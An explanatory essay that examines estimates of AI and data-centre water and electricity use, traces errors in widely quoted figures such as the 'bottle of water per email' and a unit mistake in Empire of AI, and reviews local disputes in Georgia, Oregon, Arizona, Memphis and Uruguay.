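
### How data centres lose water

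Heat leaves a data centre in two stages. Air or liquid first carries it away from the chips, which uses up no water. The building then releases the heat outdoors, and most of the water loss happens at this stage. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang et al., 2023), the source of many of the best-known water figures, describes the main methods.

In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest recirculates. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so after three to ten cycles operators drain the remaining water and replace it. Roughly 80% of the water a tower takes in evaporates. Other data centres blow outdoor air past the servers and add water only when the air is too dry or hotter than about 29°C. This usually needs less water over a year, but much of the demand comes in hot weather, when other users also need more water.

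In closed-loop cooling, sealed pipes carry the water to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, or to a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. Hardly any water evaporates, but the equipment uses more electricity. The term "closed-loop" can mislead, because a centre may have a closed loop around its chips and still send the heat to a cooling tower, which evaporates water.

Generating electricity also consumes water, since most power stations boil water to turn turbines and lose some of it. Li and colleagues put the American average at 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour. If a cooling tower evaporates one litre for every kilowatt-hour the servers use, a dry system that needs an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hours for the same job saves that litre but consumes about 0.3 litres at power stations. It would have to use an extra 0.32 kilowatt-hours before it lost more water than it saved. Dry cooling therefore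 usually reduces total water use, but it raises the power bill and, on most grids, carbon emissions. It also moves the water loss from the town with the data centre to wherever the power station is.

Many data centres use drinking water from the public supply because dirty or salty water clogs and corrodes equipment, although Amazon, Meta and Apple increasingly use treated wastewater, according to WIRED (2025).

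### Which water to count

Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, and water consumption is the part that doesn't go back. The two are fairly close at a data centre but far apart at power stations, because many stations draw huge volumes from a river and return nearly all of it, usually warmer. The American grid withdraws about 44 litres for each kilowatt-hour and consumes about three. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027, around half of Britain's annual withdrawal, and would consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion.

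Another choice is whether to include off-site water, the water that power stations use to supply the centre. Li and colleagues include it. Their formula for the water a model consumes is

water = *e* × (*s* + *p* × *g*)

where *e* is the electricity the servers use, *s* is the water that evaporates on site per kilowatt-hour, and *g* is the water that power stations consume per kilowatt-hour. The factor *p* is the centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the servers, so it adds the power that goes to cooling and other overheads. For GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, they assumed 0.004 kilowatt-hours for a medium-length reply of 150 to 300 words. With average figures for Microsoft's American data centres, that gives

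0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres, or 16.9 ml.

Only 2.2 ml of this evaporates at the data centre. The other 14.7 ml is off-site water.

The estimate also depends on location. The same formula gives 7 ml for the same reply in Ireland and 47.5 ml in Washington State. Washington's figure is high because the state gets most of its electricity from dams, and the formula includes evaporation from the lakes behind them. Andy Masley, a blogger who runs an effective altruism organisation, objects that this water would evaporate whether or not anyone used a chatbot. He calculates in *I might have found the specific way the "AI uses a bottle…"* that excluding it would cut Washington's figure to about 5.5 ml and the average American off-site figure by about half.

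Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who co-wrote a study of data-centre resource use for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told WIRED he was increasingly convinced that off-site water should not count at all, because we seldom count it for other industries. But that water is still lost, and Kirsten James of Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors, told Latitude Media that much of the electricity comes from areas exposed to drought. It is reasonable to include off-site water or leave it out, as long as both sides of a comparison are measured the same way.

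Training also uses water. Li and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 consumed 5.4 million litres, about 700,000 of them on site. That would add 54 ml to each reply if the model gave 100 million replies, but about half a millilitre if it gave ten billion. Making the chips takes water as well, possibly a great deal, but Li and colleagues left it out because manufacturers publish so little about it.

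### The bottle of water

The claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water began with a study by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues. They wrote that GPT-3 consumes a 500 ml bottle for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. An early report by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, stayed close to this estimate, giving 500 ml for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers.

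*A Bottle of Water Per Email*, a *Washington Post* article by Verma and Tan, gave a much larger figure in September 2024. Working with Ren, they estimated that GPT-4, a later model, used 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email. That was about 30 times the earlier average per reply, though the email was probably shorter than those replies. They warned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify". Two days later, Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, repeated the number and attributed it to the paper by Li and colleagues, whose calculation was for GPT-3. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* went further and attributed to that paper a figure of 500 ml for a single GPT-3 query.

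The *Post*'s figure assumes that GPT-4 used 140 watt-hours to write the email, whereas Li and colleagues assumed that GPT-3 used four watt-hours for a longer reply. Dividing the *Post*'s 519 ml by 140 watt-hours gives 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the 4.2 in the original study, so nearly all of the increase came from the higher estimate of electricity use.

Ren never published the method behind the 140 watt-hours, but Masley has offered a plausible reconstruction. In a podcast interview, Ren said he had extrapolated from smaller models and mentioned Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion numerical settings. Masley worked out from a later paper by Ren's team that this model would need about 5.1 watt-hours for a 150-word email. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion settings, about 26 times as many, and multiplying 5.1 by 26 gives about 133 watt-hours, close to Ren's 140.

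If Masley is right, the method had several faults. According to the same rumours, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion of its parameters for each word, which would mean it used about four times as much energy as the smaller model, not 26 times. The measurements of the smaller model also came from laboratory tests, and Microsoft researchers later wrote that such tests could overstate real energy use by 4 to 20 times. Masley concludes that the *Post*'s figure was 50 to 250 times too high. His range is rough because he multiplies errors that may overlap and relies on leaks about GPT-4's design. The 140 watt-hours also seems too high for the hardware. GPT-4 ran on servers that drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds. A server normally answers many people at once and takes a few seconds for each.

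In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a podcast that Bateman and Masley recorded in 2026, Masley said that Ren no longer stands by the estimate and thinks current models use about 30 times less water, which would be about 17 ml.

### What the companies report

Google published the most detailed company figure in August 2025. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot in May 2025 consumed 0.26 ml of water, or about five drops. They measured the power drawn by the machines that run Gemini, including idle machines kept ready for busy periods, added the buildings' overheads, and divided the total by the number of prompts. This gave 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt. To get the water figure, they multiplied the machines' share of that energy by 1.15 litres per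 kilowatt-hour, the average water consumption at the relevant Google data centres.

These measurements come from inside a working service, so no outsider could have made them. But the water figure of 0.26 ml leaves out the water used by power stations, training and chip manufacture. It is also the figure for the median prompt, so it doesn't reflect the extra water used by a small number of very demanding prompts. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would therefore understate Gemini's total.

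Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a similar figure two months earlier. He wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, or 0.3 ml. He did not define an average query or say what the figures included. The energy figure is at least plausible, since the research group Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3 watt-hours.

Mistral, a French AI company, reported a much higher figure than Google's 0.26 ml. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Mistral's study with the French environment agency and a consulting firm put a 400-token reply, about 300 words, at 45 ml. The study was a life-cycle assessment, which tries to count a product's effects through its whole supply chain. Both figures could be right. In the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*, Ren calls direct comparisons between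 such numbers "not really meaningful".

Both teams showed their calculations, so the gap between Google's figure and the one from Li and colleagues can be explained. Li and colleagues' figure works out to 16.9 ml per reply, which is a 500 ml bottle divided by 29.6 replies, their American average. Google's five drops, at 0.05 ml each, are about 0.25 ml. The table shows how to convert one figure into the other.

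| Step | Effect | Result (ml per prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, American average | – | 16.9 |
| Leave out the power stations | divide by 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Replace 4 watt-hours of server energy with Google's 0.22 | divide by 18 | 0.12 |
| Replace Microsoft's on-site water rate with Google's | multiply by 2.1 | 0.25 |

The largest factor in the difference is energy use, which reflects the model and its date. GPT-3, a 2020 model, used all of its 175 billion parameters for every word, and Li and colleagues had to assume its energy use. Google measured a mix of newer, more efficient models, many of them small. Whether an estimate counts the water used by power stations matters nearly as much. If that water were included at the American average, Google's prompt would use about 1 ml, four times the published figure but still only a seventeenth of the older estimate.

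Google also reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, twice what Li and colleagues had assumed for GPT-3. Their estimate was therefore plausible for its time, though many people still quote it as if it were current. The *Post*'s figure of 140 watt-hours, from later in 2024, was about 18 times too high even compared with the 8 watt-hours implied for that May.

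None of the companies' figures covers agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a long task. Energy use rises with the length of the input and the output. Masley notes that the longest input Epoch AI considered would take less than a third of 140 watt-hours, but that could still be over a hundred times as much as a typical query. If an agent made a thousand calls the size of Google's median prompt, it would evaporate about a quarter of a litre of water at the data centre and use up about a litre in total. A long agent task may therefore use about a bottle of water, an estimate that is far too high for an email.

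### The error in "Empire of AI"

*Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, is a critical account of OpenAI and its industry. It describes how residents of Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago in Chile, fought a data centre that Google wanted to build there. Local activists read all 347 pages of Google's application and found that the centre could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that it could use over a thousand times as much water as all 88,000 residents.

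Her endnotes gave the calculation. At 169 litres a second, the centre would use 5,329,584,000 litres in a year. The local water utility had reported that residents used 5,097,946 litres in 2019. Dividing the centre's annual use by the residents' gives 1,045.

Masley (2025) read the chapter because people who disagreed with him about water kept recommending the book. He knew of no building that used as much water as the sentence implied, so he checked the endnotes and divided the residents' total by the population. The result was less than 0.2 litres per person a day, although an adult needs two to four litres just to drink and the average Chilean gets about 180 from the mains. The total seemed too low by a factor of almost exactly 1,000, which suggested that somebody had confused litres with cubic metres, since a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. He also found a document giving the utility's total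 demand in cubic metres, which was consistent with this explanation.

In the comments under Masley's post, Hao then explained that the number came from a freedom of information request and had looked strange to her as well. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the utility whether it meant cubic metres but got no reply. Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story backed the figure, so she used it. Masley answered that Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of the utility's demand, or about 5.4 million cubic metres, which is close to the 5.1 million reported as litres.

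Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December. She confirmed that the utility's document had the wrong unit and took full responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. The book now says that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos", because the correct figure is 1.045 times the population's use. She also corrected a statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that amount for withdrawal, and about nine-tenths of that water goes back. Masley praised her for both changes. He made a smaller error about the same projection on the 2026 podcast, saying that about 97% of the water returns, when the study's figures imply 91%.

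Masley and Hao still disagree about the 169 litres a second, which is the most that Google could have drawn. Masley points out that Google's centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. On that basis, the Chilean centre would have used about 22% as much water as the residents, so he says the original claim was 4,500 times too high. Hao replies that nobody knows how much of its limit an unbuilt centre would use, and that companies sometimes ask for higher limits later, as Amazon did in Spain.

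Her new sentence is accurate because it says "could", but it compares the centre's upper limit with the residents' actual use. Drawing 169 litres a second all year would mean 3.9 million gallons a day, the highest withdrawal by any data centre in the figures collected by the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group. Masley's lower estimate is more likely, though it is based on one site in a different climate. Even a fifth of what 88,000 people use is a lot of water in a country that has been in drought for well over a decade. Google dropped the plan after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

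### National totals and forecasts

Most national figures for the United States come from the Berkeley laboratory. It estimated that American data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them consumed another 211 billion. Together that is less than 1% of the country's water consumption, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF.

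Masley, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), estimates that data centres account for about 0.2% of national water use, which he puts at 132 billion gallons a day. Against the same total, the Berkeley figures come to 0.04% for on-site water and about 0.5% with all off-site water included. Masley's figure lies in between, possibly because he leaves out much of the evaporation from dams. All three shares are small, and they cover every kind of data centre, most of which were not running AI in 2023.

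Data centres' on-site water use is growing quickly. The University of Colorado puts it at 5.6 billion gallons in 2014 and cites a possible 32.8 billion by 2028. That forecast is probably too low for the whole industry, because it matches the top of Berkeley's range for the largest centres alone. Li and colleagues give Berkeley's range for all centres as 40 to 74 billion gallons (150 to 280 billion litres). The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) projects 60 to 110 billion gallons by 2030. Even 110 billion gallons would be less than a quarter of 1% of present national consumption, not counting the water used by power stations.

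Industry groups like to compare data centres with golf courses. According to WIRED, the United States has about 16,000 golf courses, each using between 100,000 and two million gallons of water a day. The upper figure can't be typical, because golf would then account for a quarter of all the water Americans consume. Even at 100,000 gallons a day each, golf courses would use about 580 billion gallons a year, more than 30 times what data centres consumed on site in 2023 and over twice their total when the power stations that supply them are included.

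Farming uses far more water than either. A burger takes over 400 gallons (about 1,500 litres) to produce, enough for nearly six million prompts at Google's figure or about 90,000 at the older 16.9 ml, so the uncertainty about prompts hardly affects this comparison. The comparison does make AI's water use look somewhat less significant than it is, because farms rely heavily on rain held in the soil, while data centres mostly use water from rivers, lakes and aquifers, which is usually scarcer. A person who worries about her water footprint can still ignore her chatbot use, unless she runs agents all day.

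### What the comparisons leave out

Critics of these comparisons reply that nobody really knows the totals. According to Ren, many data centres have no water meter, so Berkeley's estimates come partly from computer simulations. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which less than a third of operators measured how efficiently they use water. ITIF adds that Berkeley's estimate leaves out power that data centres generate for themselves. Secrecy adds to the problem, as when a city in Oregon spent months in court in 2022 trying to keep Google's water use from a newspaper by calling it a trade secret. These unknowns could change data centres' share of national water use considerably, but on-site use would have to be about 25 times Berkeley's estimate to reach 1%.

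A stronger reply is that national averages don't show local shortages. Two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in areas already under high water stress, according to the Water Foundation. Researchers can allow for this by giving each litre more weight where water is scarcer. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that the West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but, by that measure, around 70% of the industry's water impact. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that data-centre water is not a national crisis in the near term but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Koomey thinks people tend to exaggerate computing's environmental effects but rejects the idea that water is never an issue.

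Annual totals also hide demand on the hottest days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of public water systems, describes the industry's yearly use as relatively modest and treats peak demand as the pressing problem, because utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants for the busiest day of the year. Typical users need about 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on that day, but data centres need from three to more than 30 times theirs, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). Microsoft requested a peak of 700,000 gallons a day for one site in Wisconsin, against an average of 23,000. American data centres could together require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity. New York City's average daily supply falls within that range. A town may therefore have to pay for a new treatment plant even when a data centre's annual figure is accurate and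 looks harmless.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) objects to comparing AI's water use with that of other industries. In *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, he imagines a product called the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water every day to spin a wheel that does nothing except amuse the people who like watching it. Its makers could truthfully say that other industries use far more water, but the machine would still be a waste. Boyd argues that people who buy jeans or eat burgers can object to AI's water use without hypocrisy if they think clothes and food are worth the water and chatbots are not.

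This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy. The water used to produce beef is a concern in itself, but it does not entitle a new industry to water. But Boyd's argument depends on AI being worth very little, as he recognises, and people who find chatbots useful will not accept that. His example also ignores the amount of water, since he expects the same verdict whether the machine uses one gallon a day or a thousand. Wasting one gallon a day is a reason not to buy the machine, but a government would hardly ban it for that. To justify stopping a data centre over water, critics need to show that it would take a lot from a place that has little to spare.

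## What harm have data centres done to their neighbours?

By May 2026 more than 50 American cities had enacted bans or moratoria on new data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Local campaigns got 20 proposed projects worth $41 billion cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, the Water Foundation reports. Campaigners often point to what happened to the neighbours of earlier data centres, and they repeatedly cite the same few places. Some of those stories have changed a good deal in the retelling.

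### Dry taps in Newton County, Georgia

Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from a Meta data centre and take their water from a private well. Tan's *New York Times* report, *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door*, describes how their dishwasher, washing machine and toilet stopped working months after construction began in 2018. Within a year the taps had slowed to a trickle, and then some ran dry. Jeff Morris traced the trouble to sediment. The couple have spent $5,000 on the problem and can't afford $25,000 for a new well. Three neighbours have also had trouble with their wells.

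The trouble started while Meta was still clearing land and putting up buildings. There were no computers to cool yet, so the data centre can't have used up the water, though many readers will take the headline to mean that it did. Meta also says that all the water it uses on the site comes from the local utility, which draws on a reservoir. If Meta is to blame, the cause must be construction. Four families, including the Morrises, filed a lawsuit in September 2026 alleging that tree-clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

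The Macon Melody's *Can construction cause sediment to settle in drinking water?* reports that it can, but doesn't establish that it did so here. Meta commissioned a study that found its construction work was unlikely to have affected the wells, because groundwater flows away from the families' land. But Meta paid for the study and began it years after the damage. The public authority that manages the industrial park did not test any wells before construction, so there is no baseline to compare with.

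In May 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez showed a congressional hearing a jar of brown water and said the only difference between it and clean water was the data centre. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promised to look into the wells, WSB-TV reported, but the agency later wrote that neither it nor the state regulates private wells. The timing and the number of affected homes suggest that construction was the cause, but wells also silt up with age. The lawsuit may be the first real test of the evidence.

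The strain on the county's public water supply is a separate and better documented problem. Meta's centre uses about 10% of the county's water. Nine more companies have applied to build there, some asking for as much as six million gallons a day, which is more than the whole county uses now. Tan reports that the county is heading for a shortage by 2030, that the water authority needs more than $250 million of recycling works, and that water rates will rise 33% in two years. In remarks published by her office, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez mentioned the 33% rise alongside the ruined wells, as if one project had caused both. Meta's centre accounts for only part of the pressure on rates, and households that rely on their own wells don't pay those rates.

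Construction has also caused trouble elsewhere. In Fayetteville, Georgia, builders of a campus for the data-centre company QTS drew about 29 million gallons of water through two connections that the county did not know about, according to flatts, a Substack writer. The county found out after residents complained of low water pressure. It billed the company but did not fine it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that officials in Wyoming held a Meta data centre in Cheyenne responsible for contaminating a water system with a rare bacterium.

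### Google's share of the water in The Dalles, Oregon

The Dalles is a city of about 16,200 people on the Columbia River, where Google opened its first data centre in 2006. Residents and conservation groups say the company takes too much of the city's water. The city's records support the numbers behind the complaint. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from Google's water use and its rounded share of the total.

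| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Share of city's water | Everyone else's use (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 12% | 760 |
| 2021 | 355 | 29% | 870 |
| 2024 | 434 | about 33% | 870 |
| 2025 | nearly 550 | nearly 40% | 830 |

The 2021 figures come from WaterWatch of Oregon's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, and the latest figures come from OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). Google's lower figure for 2021, almost 275 million gallons, counts only the water it consumed, which was 77% of what the city delivered. That share is about what one would expect from cooling towers.

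The Dalles wants to more than triple the capacity of its reservoir, using land from a national forest, and its mayor says Google is "really not a factor". *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026), an investigation for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), gives reasons to doubt that claim. In 2020 city staff told federal regulators that the reservoir would be big enough for at least another ten years. The next year, Google announced two more buildings. The mayor is right that the idea predates that announcement, since the city first planned an expansion in 1991. But everyone else's water use has not grown since 2021, so the new urgency is hard to explain without Google.

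Nobody has shown that residents have gone short of water because of Google. The Associated Press reported during a drought that some people had seen their well levels drop. But a state official told the county in 2025 that groundwater had stabilised since an aluminium smelter closed in 2000. Google has paid for about $28.5 million of wells, tanks and pumps, and given the city part of the smelter's water rights. In October 2025 the company celebrated the completion of a system that stores rainy-season water underground for dry months (Townsend, 2025, *A new water infrastructure project is increasing water security in Oregon*).

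The more likely harms are to fish and to water bills. A bigger reservoir could take more water from the Dog River, which feeds a refuge for threatened salmon and steelhead. If Congress transfers the forest land, the city will no longer need the federal environmental review that would estimate the damage. By January 2026, the House had passed the transfer bill and it was before a Senate committee.

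The city's plan forecasts that water rates in The Dalles will rise 99% by 2036. OPB first reported the rise as 7%, an error Ehrlich (2026) acknowledges in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*. The mistake may have come from the annual rate, since 99% over ten years is about 7% a year. It understated the increase, and the officials who attacked the article did not mention it. Google's payments should cover almost a quarter of the $260 million of planned works. According to Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles’ Water in Oregon*, the city needs 7.3% more water revenue next year and says it would need 23% to 27% more without money from its tax agreement with Google.

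The Dalles is not representative of other places. Data centres account for about 1.76% of water demand in Hillsboro, an Oregon city with many of them, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026).

### Project Blue, near Tucson

Project Blue is a data-centre campus on 290 acres of desert outside Tucson, Arizona, and most of the argument about it concerns a plan that its developer, Beale Infrastructure, has since dropped. Beale wanted drinking-quality water for the first two years. It would then use treated wastewater from an 18-mile pipeline that it would pay for, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Ways Project Blue might find water despite Tucson veto* (2025). In August 2025 the city council voted against the campus by refusing to annex the site, which ended Beale's hope of city water.

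Beale then switched to air cooling in a closed loop, which it said would "consume no water" for industrial cooling. Amazon, the expected tenant, found the change unacceptable and left, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*, and the project continued without Amazon.

An opponent told ABC15 that the power stations supplying even an air-cooled centre use water, and the amount could be large. At the national average for water use per unit of electricity, supplying a steady 350 megawatts, roughly what regulators approved, would consume about 2.5 billion gallons a year. Solar and wind power use far less, and Beale has promised to match all its electricity with renewable energy. The original design would have consumed nearly as much water at power stations, on top of what it evaporated on site, so switching to air cooling removed most of the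 water use that the council had objected to.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, appealed in court against the approval of the power contract. In January 2026 a campaign called No Desert Data Center and two residents sued over the county's rezoning of the land (Real Estate Daily News). Construction went ahead, although the protesters did get the design changed. In July a Tucson recycling firm stopped selling water to the building crews after a public outcry (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). In December 2025 Beale's representatives expected the centre to open in 2027, but the target is now 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

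### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

Masley, who thinks most complaints about data centres are mistaken, calls the one in Memphis "one of the biggest real problems". Elon Musk's company xAI opened the data centre, called Colossus, in 2024. The local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI generated its own with gas turbines. These turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The nearby neighbourhood of Boxtown is mostly Black and already had a lot of heavy industry around it.

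Residents alleged that xAI was running a power station without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit that represents opponents, photographed 35 turbines from the air in spring 2025. Its thermal images showed 33 giving off heat, although the mayor had said only 15 were on. xAI and the county health department relied on an exemption for equipment that stays in one place for less than a year. The department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. In January 2026 the EPA confirmed in a national rule that large turbines need permits even if they are portable, which undercut xAI's defence.

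The turbines' effect on the air people breathe is less clear. A contractor for the city sampled the air on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it tested for. It did not test for ozone, and two days of samples can't show what the air is like over a year. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen 79% since xAI arrived. But satellites measure the gas between the ground and space, and peaks can rise a lot while the average barely changes. Settling the question would require street-level readings in Boxtown from before and after the turbines started.

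The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. xAI also installed more turbines for a second data centre over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the NAACP has since begun legal action there too.

### Google in Uruguay

In 2023 Uruguay had its worst drought in more than 70 years. The state water company mixed salty estuary water into the supply for Montevideo, the capital, and many people had to buy bottled water. Google was then planning a data centre in the neighbouring department of Canelones, and the government treated its water needs as confidential. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, sued the environment ministry for the figures and won. The centre was to use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home.

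Protesters said "it's not drought, it's pillage", but Google had not yet built its data centre, so it could not have caused the shortage. Their objection to the plan was much stronger, because a country that could not give its capital fresh water had good reason to question a new customer that large. Google replaced the design with a smaller, air-cooled one and started building in 2024. As in Cerrillos, Chile, opponents got what they wanted on water before the company had drawn any, and the figure they used was accurate.

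### How a data centre changes other people's electricity bills

New demand can raise or lower household electricity rates. A utility has large fixed costs, such as power lines, that it must recover however much electricity it sells. Suppose these come to $1 billion a year and it sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. If serving it adds $100 million of fixed costs, the charge falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, because the utility has to build new lines and substations, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. Households gain only if the data centre adds less than $200 million, or if regulators make it pay the difference.

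Capacity markets can raise bills much faster. PJM, the company that runs the grid from the Mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Every winning station gets the same price, set by the most expensive one PJM needs. When data centres add demand faster than companies build power stations, the price rises for all the capacity in the region, including old stations that would have run anyway.

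The capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to $329, the most the rules allow, within two years, flatts writes. A household that draws three kilowatts at the peak would pay about $360 a year for capacity instead of $32, or about $27 more a month, if its utility passed on the whole cost. PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for roughly $9 billion of the cost in a single year. In January 2026 it put the total over three auctions at about $23 billion, much of it due to data centres that companies had planned but not yet built.

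Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices generally rose less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more. This is compatible with the PJM figures. Many states had spare capacity in those years, so new customers mainly helped to pay for existing equipment, whereas PJM has now run short of capacity.

Virginia's legislative audit commission concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their fair share of the state's costs, but that unchecked growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household electricity bill by 2040. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average cost of generating power in the US by 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia. Both estimates are model projections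 that depend on how many of the planned data centres companies build.

Nobody yet knows how the Project Blue data centre will affect its neighbours in Tucson. The state's utility regulator voted four to one to approve Tucson Electric Power's contract with Project Blue, and its vice-chairman said that "growth pays for growth" (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025). Attorney General Mayes objects to a clause that lets the utility and the developer set rates between themselves (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*). She has also attacked the utility's request to raise rates by 14%, while the utility's president says critics of the contract are spreading false claims (Deseret News, 2026). The utility requested the increase months before regulators approved the contract, so the request is weak evidence of how the data centre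 will affect bills.

### The 267% rise in electricity bills

In September 2025, Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* reported that wholesale electricity near data centres cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. This has become the most widely repeated figure about data centres and electricity, but it is repeated as a claim that they have raised household bills by 267%. Bloomberg had compared wholesale prices at thousands of nodes, the points on the grid where operators set a price for power, and 267% was the largest increase it found. Wholesale prices are what utilities pay for power, which is only part of what households pay.

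Masley traces the figure to a single node in New York, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed. He presumably means Indian Point, whose last reactor shut in April 2021, between the two dates Bloomberg compared. Losing a large power station raises nearby prices whether or not anyone builds a data centre. The comparison also exaggerates the change because it starts in 2020, when reduced demand during the pandemic and cheap gas made wholesale prices unusually low.

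CBS News then presented the 267% as a rise in consumers' bills. Masley writes that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that this mischaracterised Bloomberg's figure, but that politicians such as Senator Elizabeth Warren went on to repeat the mistake. He is right that Bloomberg's article gave the figure for wholesale power. But he is a little generous to Bloomberg in describing the error as a game of telephone, because the article had a headline about power bills and told readers that customers were paying for the increase.

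The average American household paid roughly 30% more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2020, a rise somewhat above general inflation. Data centres caused only part of the increase. Fuel prices, storm damage and the replacement of old power lines also contributed.

### Noise, tax breaks and secrecy

Besides water and power use, neighbours complain about noise and light. Cooling fans and chillers make a low hum that can go on day and night. Virginia's audit commission found that the hum is usually too quiet to damage hearing or break local rules, but that its constancy troubles some people who live close by. Those rules can understate the hum, since most measure noise in A-weighted decibels, a scale that discounts low notes because people hear them less well. A 100-hertz hum with an unweighted level of 65 decibels measures about 46 on this scale, so residents who feel it through the walls may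 be told that the site complies. The families suing Meta in Georgia complain of both noise and bright lights at night. Meta apologised to the Morrises in a June 2025 letter that described how it would dim and screen the lights, though it denied harming their water.

Tax breaks are easier to document. Under agreements with The Dalles and its county, Google gets a 92% discount on property taxes for its data centres, where it employs about 200 people. ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply* puts the tax breaks at up to $260 million. But Columbia Community Connection's *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally* reports that the newest centre produced $9.8 million in taxes and fees in 2025, nearly double the early projections. How good the deal was for the city depends on whether Google would have built there without the discount,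 which only Google knows. In Georgia, legislators passed a bill to repeal the state's incentives, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it because he thought it would hurt economic development.

Secrecy has probably done the companies the most avoidable damage. Developers commonly ask officials and landowners to sign non-disclosure agreements before revealing who they are or what they want. They argue that publicity would drive up land prices and help competitors. Residents therefore often hear about a project only after officials have negotiated the terms, and a landowner who has signed can't compare offers with neighbours. Memphis officials signed agreements to begin talks with xAI, and Racine County in Wisconsin released a Microsoft centre's expected water use only after a lawsuit, according to the Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta's New Data Center Promises Growth*. Some of the companies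 applying for water in Newton County used aliases.

The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret. Google paid more than $100,000 towards the case, which the city dropped after 13 months. A Google executive told Oregon Public Broadcasting that the company had been protecting the physical security of its sites. Physical security is a poor reason to hide an annual water total, which Google now publishes.

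Pima County, where Project Blue is, put a time limit on new secrecy agreements in September 2025. But the county's lawyers reportedly concluded that it could not change old ones. A year later, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) revealed that one of those agreements had concealed another proposed data centre. In Georgia, the county authority behind a proposed OpenAI campus faces two lawsuits. The second alleges breaches of the state's open-government laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center*.

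### Sorting the complaints

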